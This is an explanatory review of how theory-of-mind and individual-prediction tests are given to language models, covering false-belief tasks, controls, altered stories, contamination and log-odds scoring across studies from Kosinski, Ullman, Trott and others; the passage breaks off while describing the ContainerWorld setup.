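# Theory-of-Mind and Individual-Prediction Tests as Measures of What AI Systems Know About People

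## What the tests ask and what counts as knowing about people

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and use these to explain or predict their behaviour. Psychologists have tested apes and children for it since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have given similar tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tester usually tells a short story and asks what one of the characters believes or will do next.

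Individual-prediction tests use real people instead of characters. Researchers give a model some facts about a person, or some of their earlier answers, and ask it to predict how that person will answer a survey question or choose in an experiment. They then compare the prediction with what the person actually said or did.

Researchers use both kinds of tests to measure how much an AI system knows about people. Some AI safety proposals involve withholding that knowledge from a system, and anyone who tried this would need to check how much the system had learned anyway.

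### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who wanted to know whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to others. They used the word "theory" because nobody can observe a mental state directly and because a system of inferences about mental states can be used to predict behaviour. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videos of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials.

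Premack and Woodruff did not think this score settled the question. Matching objects in the photographs to objects in the video would not have helped Sarah, because they had put every object into every scene. But they conceded that the first experiment could not rule out that she had recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it. She might also have chosen what she would do herself in the man's place, so they filmed the same problems with two different actors. Sarah picked the successful outcome eight times out of eight for her favourite trainer, but only twice out of eight for a man she showed no affection for, and otherwise chose photographs of failures and mishaps for him. This difference counts against the idea that she was only putting herself in the actor's place.

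Primatologists at first answered no to the question about chimpanzees, and child psychologists took it up instead, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief task in 1983. In one well-known version, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out. The child must show where Maxi will look. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in *Theory of Mind*, an entry in PsychTable's online catalogue of psychological traits, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of cases.

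Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task in 1985 for use with autistic children, and their version became the standard one. It runs like this:

- Sally has a basket and Anne has a box. Sally hides a marble in the basket and goes out.
- While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble to the box.
- Sally comes back. Where will she look for her marble?

The right answer is the basket. Sally did not see the move, so she still believes the marble is where she left it. A child who answers "the box" has said where the marble is and ignored what Sally knows. The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If it were true, a child could pass by pointing to the marble's real location without thinking about Sally. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child must also follow two characters, work out that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both hiding places.

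A true-belief control is a matched version of the story in which the character knows the truth. Sally watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer changes to the box. In many versions Sally then leaves and returns, which keeps the story as close as possible to the original.

Many children who have just learned to pass the false-belief task start failing the seemingly easy control at about four and recover only at eight to ten. The psychologist William Fabricius and colleagues explain this with a rule that doesn't involve beliefs: someone who cannot see a thing does not know about it, and someone who does not know will act wrongly. The rule gives the correct answer, the basket, in the original story. It gives the same answer, now wrongly, in a control where Sally leaves and returns, because she cannot see into the box when she comes back.

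Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, argue that children who fail these tasks do understand beliefs but are confused by a question whose answer seems too obvious to ask for. They tested 165 children aged four to seven. In the decisive condition, one character had a true belief and another a false one, so the question had a point, and the children answered correctly about both. The seeing rule cannot produce that pattern. Fabricius replied in 2026 that the result came from the older children and that the four-and-a-half-year-olds were at chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answered that he had included children who failed the false-belief task. In an exploratory analysis without those children, every age group scored at least 75%. They allow that children who understand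 beliefs may still fall back on the rule at times. Similarly, a machine could pass the false-belief story by following a very simple rule, or fail the true-belief control because the question is odd.

Researchers also vary how deeply the beliefs are nested, which they call the order of belief. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) define it using Sally and Anne. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order. Some benchmarks for language models go up to the fourth order. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps of nesting were enough to make people uncomfortable.

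### Giving the test to a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers first train the model on very large amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and then train it further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer human raters prefer (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

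To test such a model, the researcher types in the story and the question and scores the reply. Some researchers also look at the probabilities behind the reply. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o about a man named Jason who stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. They stated what fruit each container held, what Jason believed it held and which fruit he liked, then asked which container he would open. They ran all 243 combinations of these facts in November 2024 and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "box" and "basket" each time.

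Presenting a test as a written story instead of a puppet show can affect the result. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) observe in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that readers expect every sentence to matter. If a story says that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in a bag, that detail hints that Sam will have to rely on the label, though nobody would notice it in a puppet show.

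Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The Sally-Anne story appears in many articles and web pages, so a model may complete it from memory. Keller and Eisenmann report that critics raised this objection to the high scores of OpenAI's GPT-4, because researchers had taken the items from earlier published work. Writing new items helps only for a while, because a company can update its model on the very items it failed. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". They compare it to a multiplication program that looks up every answer in a table and adds a new line whenever it gets one wrong, which raises its score without teaching it to multiply. For this reason, they recommend testing models whose weights are public and fixed.

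Even a new item can have a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers without requiring the ability the test is meant to measure. In a badly made multiple-choice test, the right option may share more words with the question than the wrong ones do. Other shortcuts draw on knowledge of the world. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. If the two rooms were swapped, the same rule would give the wrong answer.

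### Three kinds of knowledge about people

The Sally-Anne task is meant to test general knowledge of how minds work, namely that people act on what they believe and that their beliefs depend on what they have seen and heard. Sally has no age, politics or past, and nobody needs these details to solve the task. A visitor who has just arrived in a foreign country has this general knowledge. She can tell that a commuter who missed the announcement of a platform change will walk to the wrong platform, even though she doesn't know how many of the locals trust their government or what the commuter would say about it.

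Knowing what groups of people tend to say is a different kind of knowledge. A table of poll results by age and party can give a good estimate of how older voters will split on a tax question. The table doesn't represent anyone's beliefs or reasons, so it doesn't help answer the question about Sally. It also doesn't show which of two voters of the same age and party will differ from the rest of their group.

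A system can also know about one particular person without knowing about people in general. A program that stores a woman's answers to last year's survey and repeats them this year will predict her well if her opinions are stable, but it contains nothing about anyone else or about why she holds those opinions. Premack and Woodruff saw the same difficulty with Sarah. They planned to show her an adult and a young child with the same unlit heater and see whether she expected different things of them. If she had already watched adults succeed and children fail at that task, they wrote, they would learn little from correct choices, since she could be remembering. They wanted her to work out what each person would do in a situation she had not seen.

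People usually have some of all three kinds of knowledge and mix them freely, and a language model may do the same. This makes individual predictions harder to score, because a model can get many of a person's answers right from group knowledge alone. Researchers therefore need accuracy measures that separate knowledge of the group from knowledge of the individual. It also means that a high score in one family of tests is weak evidence of how a model would do in the other. A model that handles nested beliefs perfectly may know little about what retired teachers think of immigration, and even less about what a particular retired teacher thinks.

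### Three readings of a high score

An AI system that does well on a set of these tests may have a causal model of mental states and behaviour, meaning an internal account of how beliefs and desires produce actions. It may instead have learned an association between situations and behaviour, for example that people in stories go back to where they left things. Or it may be using a shortcut tied to the test format. All three can produce the same score on the original items, but their scores differ when the items are changed.

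| Reading | The story changes | The task changes | The person changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Answers follow what the character has seen and wants, even in an unfamiliar setting | Predictions of actions agree with inferences about beliefs | Answers change where the new person knows or wants something different |
| Learned association | Answers are right in familiar kinds of story and get worse as the stories grow stranger | Success on a common type of question may not carry over to a rarer one | Answers suit a typical person and miss an unusual one |
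| Format shortcut | The usual answer returns when the facts no longer support it, or the score falls once the cue is gone | The score falls towards guessing | Answers stay the same unless the wording also changes |

Sally can illustrate each column. If Anne's box is made of clear glass, Sally will see the marble as soon as she walks in, so the answer should change to the box. The task changes if we say that Sally went straight to the box and ask what she must have believed. Muchovej and colleagues require that the beliefs and desires a system infers from an action lead it to predict that same action, though its theory of mind may differ from the human one and may even be wrong. They also expect the theory to apply across settings, so that a problem about fruit in containers and a logically identical one about film screenings get matching answers. The person changes if we replace Sally with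 a girl who has lost three marbles to Anne this week, who might well try the box first.

Real results are harder to sort than the table suggests. Premack and Woodruff thought that people rely on associations in familiar situations and on theories in new ones, so a mixed pattern in a machine would not be strange. Psychologists also disagree about what people do when they read minds. Hu and colleagues review several proposals, including that people use their own decision-making to simulate someone else's and that they go directly from visible behaviour to a mental state. Hu and colleagues therefore separate whether a model gives the answers people give from whether it reaches them by the same computation. They think much of the disagreement over machine theory of mind comes from researchers answering different questions. They give the example of a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead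 whenever it detects a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to check whether an animal recognises its own reflection, but nobody would conclude that the robot recognised itself.

Interpreting a model's failure takes as much care as interpreting its success. A model that gives the wrong answer about the glass box may have lost track of Sally's belief, or it may have failed to infer that people can see inside a glass box. Hu and colleagues note that human participants also did worse on altered stories of this kind, though not as badly as the models. They recommend using separate controls for each extra demand and comparing models with measured human scores, rather than assuming, as researchers often do, that people would get everything right.

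Correct forecasts about real people can be interpreted in the same ways. A model might predict a woman's answer to a question about a new tax from an understanding of her reasons, from a learned pattern in how people like her answer, or from the fact that most respondents tick "somewhat agree". If the researcher tests only questions that closely resemble ones she has already answered, all three methods may predict her answers well. A question on an unfamiliar subject, or one where she disagrees with most people like her, is more likely to distinguish them.

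## Standard psychological tests given to language models

The best-known studies in this field gave language models the same kinds of tests that psychologists give children and adults. They mostly tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or other models available in 2023, so their scores are out of date. But later researchers reuse the studies' designs and still disagree about what the results meant.

### Kosinski's false-belief tasks

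In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave eleven models 40 false-belief tasks. To limit contamination, he used new stories written in August 2021 by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis.

Half of the tasks follow the Sally-Anne pattern, and the other half use a container with a misleading label. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two separate sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, which tests whether the model has followed the story. In the second, she phones a friend to say what she has found, and the right word is "chocolate".

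A model could get this right by repeating the label, or by assuming that characters in such stories are always mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three true-belief controls to each task. For the popcorn bag they were:

- Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label.
- The label says "popcorn".
- A cousin phones Sam to tell her what is really in the bag, and Sam believes it.

In all three, Sam should tell her friend "popcorn". Kosinski also made a reversed copy of each of the four stories by swapping the two snacks, which gave eight stories with two sentences to complete in each. A model solved the task only if it completed all 16 sentences correctly. Under this strict standard, a model that got 95% of the sentences right, with errors scattered at random, would solve only about 44% of the tasks.

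The smaller and older models solved none of the tasks. GPT-3 (davinci-003, November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5 (March 2023) each solved 20%, and GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%. GPT-4 did better on tasks with misleading labels (90%) than on tasks with moved objects (60%). Kosinski compared these results with children's average scores from 178 earlier studies and put GPT-4 level with six-year-olds. The comparison is rough because studies of children are usually scored more leniently.

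The controls made a large difference to the older model. In the first version of the study, which had no controls, davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks. Its score fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories at his reviewers' request, and to 20% when he added the controls, so it failed at least one control in two thirds of the tasks whose false-belief stories it had completed correctly. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75% across the same changes.

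Kosinski accepts that memory and shortcuts probably explain some of the correct answers. He doubts that they explain all of GPT-4's, because the same shortcut would have to produce different answers to nearly identical stories. A published reply, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), suggested that developers had probably trained the newer models on such tasks, because the scores had risen so suddenly. It called for stories with a radically different structure, since changing only the names and objects leaves the old pattern in place. Tomer Ullman had already shown that small alterations, such as making a container transparent, could cause davinci-003 to fail, though Kosinski answered that the model might simply not understand transparency.

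### Irony, hints and social blunders

A false-belief task covers only a small part of how people infer what others think, feel and intend. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used five tests, which covered false beliefs, irony, hints, "strange stories" about matters such as misdirection, and faux pas, in which someone unknowingly says something hurtful. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B during 2023, running each test 15 times per model. They compared the models with 250 people and recruited more for follow-up experiments, 1,907 in total. They also wrote new items for the four tests that were already public.

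All three models got nearly every false-belief story right, as did the people. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 20% in Kosinski's study, but the scoring there was stricter, giving credit only for 16 correct answers in a row. Kosinski's controls were also harder because they changed what the character knew about the object, whereas in Strachan and colleagues' control the second character moves a different object.

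GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, and LLaMA2-70B did worse than people on all three. On the faux pas test, however, LLaMA2-70B did better than people, GPT-4 did worse, and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. The GPT models recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but they usually answered the key question by saying that the story did not give enough information. They answered that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses.

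Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 answered correctly every time, and GPT-3.5 missed the faux pas in only about 9% of items. They concluded that the GPT models had made the right inference but were too cautious to commit to it. They suggested that this caution came from training meant to stop the models from stating things without evidence.

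LLaMA2-70B's high score also needed checking. The speaker in a faux pas story never knows that the remark is offensive, so a model that always answers "didn't know" gets full marks. The researchers wrote six new stories, each in three versions that implied the speaker didn't know, implied the speaker did know, or left the matter open. Answers from a new group of 900 people varied with the version, as did those from both GPT models. LLaMA2-70B answered no differently when the story implied knowledge than when it left the matter open. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those in which most people saw none. The original scores had misleadingly made LLaMA2-70B look better than people at recognising blunders and GPT-4 look worse.

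### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested more deeply nested beliefs. The team, most of them at Google, wrote seven stories of about 200 words and 20 true-or-false statements for each. Ten statements concerned what the characters thought or felt, and ten concerned facts in the story, as a control for memory and sentence length. The researchers collected 29,259 responses from adults in the United Kingdom, each of whom judged a single statement.

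They ran three Google models in February 2023 and two OpenAI models around the end of that year. The table gives the percentage of statements about mental states that the two best models and the human participants judged correctly. The paper counts the respondent's own belief as the first order, so its orders 2 to 6 appear here as first to fifth to match the numbering used earlier for Sally and Anne.

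| Order of belief | Flan-PaLM (Google) | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Second | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| Third | 79 | 73 | 82 |
| Fourth | 77 | 82 | 98 |
| Fifth | 71 | 93 | 82 |
| All orders | 84 | 89 | 90 |

The other three models did much worse. GPT-3.5 was no better than chance, and Google's LaMDA answered "true" to everything.

The overall gap between GPT-4 and people was not statistically significant, so the paper's title fairly describes these scores. The abstract also says that GPT-4 outperformed adults on the most deeply nested beliefs, but that difference was not significant either. People did significantly better than GPT-4 at the fourth order.

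The percentages for people are probably higher than a typical person working alone would have scored. For each statement, Street and colleagues used the answer that most participants gave, which cancels out many individual mistakes.

People and GPT-4 both did better on some deeper beliefs than on third-order ones, which is odd. The researchers suggest that people switch to a different way of thinking when beliefs are nested deeply enough, and that GPT-4 may have picked up the pattern from human writing. They looked for something unusual in the third-order statements and found nothing. Still, each order had only 14 statements, so two or three awkward ones could shift a score by 14 to 21 percentage points.

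### Measuring a model's preference with log odds

The studies above tested few models, mostly from companies that do not publish their training data. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It reused 192 passages that Trott and others had written for a 2023 study of GPT-3, along with that study's answers from 613 people, who had each read one passage and completed its last sentence.

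In one passage, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is away. David comes back, wants to serve the wine, and "thinks the wine is in the" garage or fridge. There are twelve such stories in 16 versions each, because the researchers varied four things independently:

- whether the first character sees the move
- whether the last sentence says what the character thinks or where the character looks
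- which of the two places the passage mentions first
- which of them it mentions last

A rule such as "name the last place mentioned" therefore gets only half of the passages right.

The researchers did not ask the models to write an answer. They read off the probability that each model gave to the two possible next words and calculated the log odds:

log odds = ln(probability of the original place ÷ probability of the new place)

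Suppose someone has moved a book from a box to a basket. If the model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the log odds are ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2) = ln 3, or about 1.1. The remaining 0.2 belongs to other words and does not affect the result. The log odds are positive when the model favours the original place and negative when it favours the new one. If the two probabilities were swapped, the log odds would be about −1.1.

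The researchers measured accuracy by counting how often the log odds had the right sign, positive when the character missed the move and negative when the character saw it. They counted a model as sensitive to what the character knew if its log odds were reliably lower when the character had seen the move. A model can be sensitive in this sense and still have low accuracy. For example, a model with average log odds of 2 when the character was away and 1 when the character was watching is sensitive, but if it favours the box in every passage, its accuracy is 50%.

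Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive. The most accurate model reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people, and the average across all the models was 56.4%, not far above chance. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the values set during training. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction training made a reliable difference once size was taken into account. The best results came from versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, less than half as many as the largest model in the main sample. The researchers also tested seven bigger models, most with about 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, so none beat the best smaller model.

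Trott and colleagues also tested whether patterns in language could account for how people answer. If they could, knowing whether David had seen the move would not help predict people's answers once a model's log odds for the passage were known. The researchers would then say that the model "explained away" the human effect. None of the 41 models did, because whether David had seen the move still helped predict people's answers after the researchers controlled for the log odds.

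This suggests that people use something besides the language patterns these models have learned, such as experience with other people. A language model might still capture the effect, since larger models came closer to people's answers. The best one accounted for 26% of the variation between passages in how people responded.

People and models were also more likely to choose the original place when the sentence said that John "thinks" the book is there than when it said that he "looks for" it there. A speaker who knew that the book was in the box would normally say that John "knows" it is there, so "thinks" hints that he is mistaken. The effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models. Language patterns could therefore be enough to explain how people respond to "thinks", though they do not fully explain how people respond to what John has seen.

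### How size and further training change the errors

An average score across all the passages can hide opposite errors. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models from six families on the same 192 items, with either "thinks" or "goes to get" in the last sentence. It found that larger models did better on the false-belief versions and worse on the true-belief ones. The table gives the results for three sizes of OLMo 2 after its main training but before any training to follow instructions.

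| What the character saw | Last sentence | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move | "goes to get" | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Missed the move | "thinks" | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Saw the move | "goes to get" | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Saw the move | "thinks" | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The smallest of these models almost always gave the object's real location after "goes to get", whatever the character had seen. The middle one usually gave the old location after "thinks", even when the character had watched the object move. Without true-belief controls, its 94% score on false beliefs would look impressive. People also found the true-belief versions somewhat harder, but the difference was much smaller.

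Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute this to the way people use the word "thinks", which often marks a belief as uncertain or wrong. They tested the idea by calculating how "thinks" changes the internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, then adding that change to its activity on passages with "goes to get". The model got better at those passages when the character had a false belief and worse when the belief was true, which fits their explanation. They think the word and the familiar plot can help or hinder reasoning about beliefs, but they don't take this result as proof that the models cannot do such reasoning at all.

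Models trained to follow instructions were more accurate overall than the basic versions, and the wording affected them a little less. Models trained further in step-by-step reasoning also improved overall, but they relied more on the word "thinks" and did worse on true beliefs. The researchers measured only the probability of the next word, so these models could not write out any reasoning first, and the result may underestimate how well they do in normal use.

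### Why small and frontier models give different pictures

Differences between the models only partly explain the gap between the near-perfect false-belief scores of 2023 and the weak results of 2026. LLaMA2-70B got almost every false-belief story right in Strachan and colleagues' study, while its successor, Llama 3 70B, reached at most 73.4% on Trott and colleagues' passages. Those passages are harder to answer using shortcuts, because half of them are true-belief versions and the order of the two places varies. The models also had to respond with a single word, but asking a direct question instead raised the average accuracy of 21 instruction-trained models only from 59.4% to 62%.

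Researchers choose small open models because they can examine them more fully. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the data used to train OLMo 2 and found none of the test passages in it, a check that nobody outside OpenAI can make for GPT-4. Some companies also withhold the word probabilities that these methods need, which is why Street and colleagues could not include Google's Gemini. Choosing small open models leaves out the most capable systems, which Trott and colleagues acknowledge would plausibly score higher. Their results show how much certain models learned from text but do not set an upper limit for frontier models.

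*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) gave newer frontier models a more demanding kind of test, in which they had to create beliefs in others through their actions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did better. GPT-5's scores on false-belief tasks were very similar whether it had to act or only answer questions, though no people took the question-and-answer version.

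A perfect score on false-belief tasks would not show that a model can predict how well people do on them. A model that predicted a correct answer from every participant in Trott and colleagues' study would have been wrong about roughly one in six of the 613.

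## Altered stories and logically matched problems

Researchers can test for a shortcut by changing a story so that the shortcut and the character's knowledge lead to different answers. They can also write two problems with the same logic but different subject matter and check whether a model's answers match.

### The transparent bag

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) starts from Kosinski's story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but doesn't see what is in the bag. In the first version of Kosinski's study, the model completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". OpenAI's davinci-003, which Ullman calls GPT-3.5, gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

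Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic and added a statement that you can see what is inside. Sam still reads the label, but now she can also see the popcorn, so the right answer is "popcorn". The model gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

The rule "people believe what the label says" would produce both results. It gives the right answer when the label is Sam's only evidence and the wrong one when she can see the contents. A system that worked out what Sam could see would have changed its answer.

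The rule doesn't fully describe the model's answers, however. Ullman also gave it a prompt that said Sam was delighted to find the bag and ended "She loves eating". In the transparent version, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. He first reported that it chose "chocolate" here too, but that prompt contained an extra space, and removing the space changed the answer. The model was therefore not simply copying the label, but its answers did not reflect a consistent view of what Sam believed.

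Ullman made seven other changes, some to the popcorn story and some to a story about a cat. In the original cat story, John puts the cat in a basket and leaves. Mark then moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and John comes back. The table shows the probability the model gave to the wrong answer when asked what the character believes.

| Story | Change | Right answer | Probability of the wrong answer |
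|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam cannot read | Anything but a confident "chocolate" | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend has told Sam it is popcorn, and she believes the friend | Popcorn | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | The box | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | The box | 97% |
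| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The box | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The box | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails on 213 × 261, nobody should call it more than 99% successful at multiplication, because it has probably memorised the easy answers.

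This argument works only if the altered story tests the same ability as the original. Ullman admits that the model's failure on the version with the cat on top of the containers may have come from an error about the scene rather than about John's beliefs. That explanation is less plausible for the question about Mark. He put the cat in the box himself, so answering correctly did not require working out what anyone could see.

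### Stress tests of later models

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) built a larger set of tests from Ullman's changes by writing altered versions of Kosinski's 40 stories. They gave these to several OpenAI models, including the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended hints.

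GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly in the original stories about moved objects. It scored 83.3% when someone trustworthy told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object sat on them instead of inside. The samples were small, with 73 examples in total across the five kinds of story.

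An older model, davinci-002, did better than GPT-4 on three of the four altered versions. It scored 66.7% with transparent containers, 71.4% with objects on top of the containers and 93.8% on questions about the person who moved the object. It may not have understood people better, though, because it did worse than GPT-4 on the original stories. A model that tends to name the object's real location will fail the original stories and pass the altered ones without considering anyone's beliefs.

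Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why the newer models attributed false beliefs to characters who had none. People rarely write down the obvious, so a model trained on their writing may predict a surprising ending. Training a model to be helpful may also lead it to treat every detail as important, including a label that the character doesn't need to read.

They also give an example with nothing transparent in it. Natalie and Michal are in a room together. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. The story never says that Natalie leaves, but ChatGPT answered that she would look in box A because she had not seen the move. The answer apparently came from the more familiar version of the story, in which the first character is away when the object is moved.

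These scores are old and don't show how a model from 2025 or 2026 would answer. But part of the same pattern appeared in a 2026 study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who did not test transparent containers but found that larger versions of OLMo 2 did worse on true-belief stories.

A new model could also score well on Ullman's own stories because of contamination, since the stories have been online since 2023. Ullman expected this problem and chose not to publish a program for generating more alterations. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers for spoiling the examples in his paper.

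### What else an altered story tests

To solve the transparent-bag problem, a model must infer that Sam can see through the plastic, that she looks at the bag while reading the label, that she recognises what she sees, and that she believes what she sees over what the label says. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) added these inferences to the story one at a time to find out which one the models were missing.

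In one story used by Pi and colleagues, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The model must complete "She loves eating" with "ice cream" or "jam". They used 14 such stories and sampled 20 answers to each version from GPT-3.5 and from the June 2023 GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. They ran the last two versions only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3.5 model by then.

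| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22 | 20 |
| The container is "see-through" | 19 | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19 | 20 |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33 | 36 |
| Anna looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |
| Anna looks at the container and recognises what it says | – | 27 |
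| Anna looks at the container and visualises what is inside | – | 56 |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped a little, and saying that she recognised the contents raised GPT-4's score to 90%. A nearly identical sentence about recognising the label left the score at 27%, so the story's extra length cannot explain most of the gain.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the story to ones in its training data, because the version it got right was no closer to Kosinski's originals than the version it got wrong. But they still think the missing step matters. Knowing that people recognise what they look at is arguably part of theory of mind, so a system with a robust theory of mind should not need the hint. The hint also comes close to stating what Anna knows, so the model has less to work out about her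 mind.

Keller and Eisenmann interpret these results more generously. They attribute many of the errors to poor knowledge of the physical world, since a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. The table only partly supports this. If transparency itself were the problem, telling the model that anyone could see inside should have helped. Gaps in physical knowledge also cannot explain why a model answers as if Mark had forgotten where he put the cat.

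Hu and colleagues note that people also do worse on altered stories, though not as badly as the models. This is a problem for Shapira and colleagues' view that a model does not have theory of mind in general if it fails even one theory-of-mind task, because many people would fail by that standard.

### The dispute over Kosinski's findings in *PNAS*

*PNAS* published the final version of Kosinski's study in 2024. In July 2025 it published a critical letter from Pang and colleagues, who suspected that developers had trained the newer models on theory-of-mind tasks.

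The letter drew on animal research, where scientists who follow a principle called Morgan's Canon explain an animal's behaviour by the simplest mental ability that could produce it. Pang and colleagues accept that this principle may be hard to justify, but they warn against overlooking learned associations, which even a simple electronic circuit can form. Language models learn from people's writing and ratings. Since those people have a theory of mind, a model might pass the tests by reproducing patterns in that writing and those ratings.

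They proposed the transparent container as a check because a model trained on false-belief tasks would tend to predict a false belief in any story with the familiar structure, even when the character could see the contents. They took the idea from a goggles experiment that tested whether chimpanzees could use their own experience to judge what a competitor could see. They want evidence from many different kinds of test before anyone concludes that language models have a theory of mind, though they do not rule it out.

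Six months before the letter, Dolan (2025) reported in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* that Kosinski thinks predicting what people will say requires a model of the psychology behind it. A language model might therefore acquire something like theory of mind as a by-product of getting better at language, without anyone training it on the tests.

GPT-4 also passed nearly all of his controls for misleading labels. A model that always reported a false belief would fail them. In one control, Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label. But in Pi and colleagues' test, the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 got only 36% right when Anna looked at a transparent container before reading the label. It apparently could work out what someone learns by looking into a bag, but not by looking through a transparent container. This failure seems too specific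 to come from a general habit of reporting false beliefs, so failing the letter's proposed check would not clearly prove special training.

This dispute stems from a dilemma that Kosinski posed in 2023: either models that pass valid tests have theory of mind, or psychologists need to reconsider what the tests measure in children. Ullman rejects the choice because people judge a behaviour partly by how it comes about. We can ignore a recorded "have a nice day" set off by a motion detector, though it would be rude to ignore a person who said it. Similarly, a test could be good evidence about a child and poor evidence about a machine that has processed vastly more text. If he is right, passing every altered story would not settle whether a machine has theory of mind, and researchers would also need to know something about how it reached its answers.

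### Fruit in containers and films at a festival

Muchovej and colleagues tested directly whether GPT-4o has a causal model of minds by checking for coherence, abstractness and consistency. A coherent theory of mind systematically combines beliefs, desires and costs to predict actions. An abstract one carries over to new settings, and a consistent one produces inferences that fit its predictions.

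Their first setting, ContainerWorld, is the story of Jason, the nearby box and the basket 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, so there are nine possible arrangements. Jason can believe any of the nine, whatever the containers really hold, and he likes apples, oranges or both. Combining nine arrangements, nine beliefs and three preferences gives the 243 cases.

Suppose Jason likes oranges and dislikes apples. If he believes the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, he should walk to the basket, even if the oranges are really in the box. If he believes both hold oranges, he should open the box, because it is closer.

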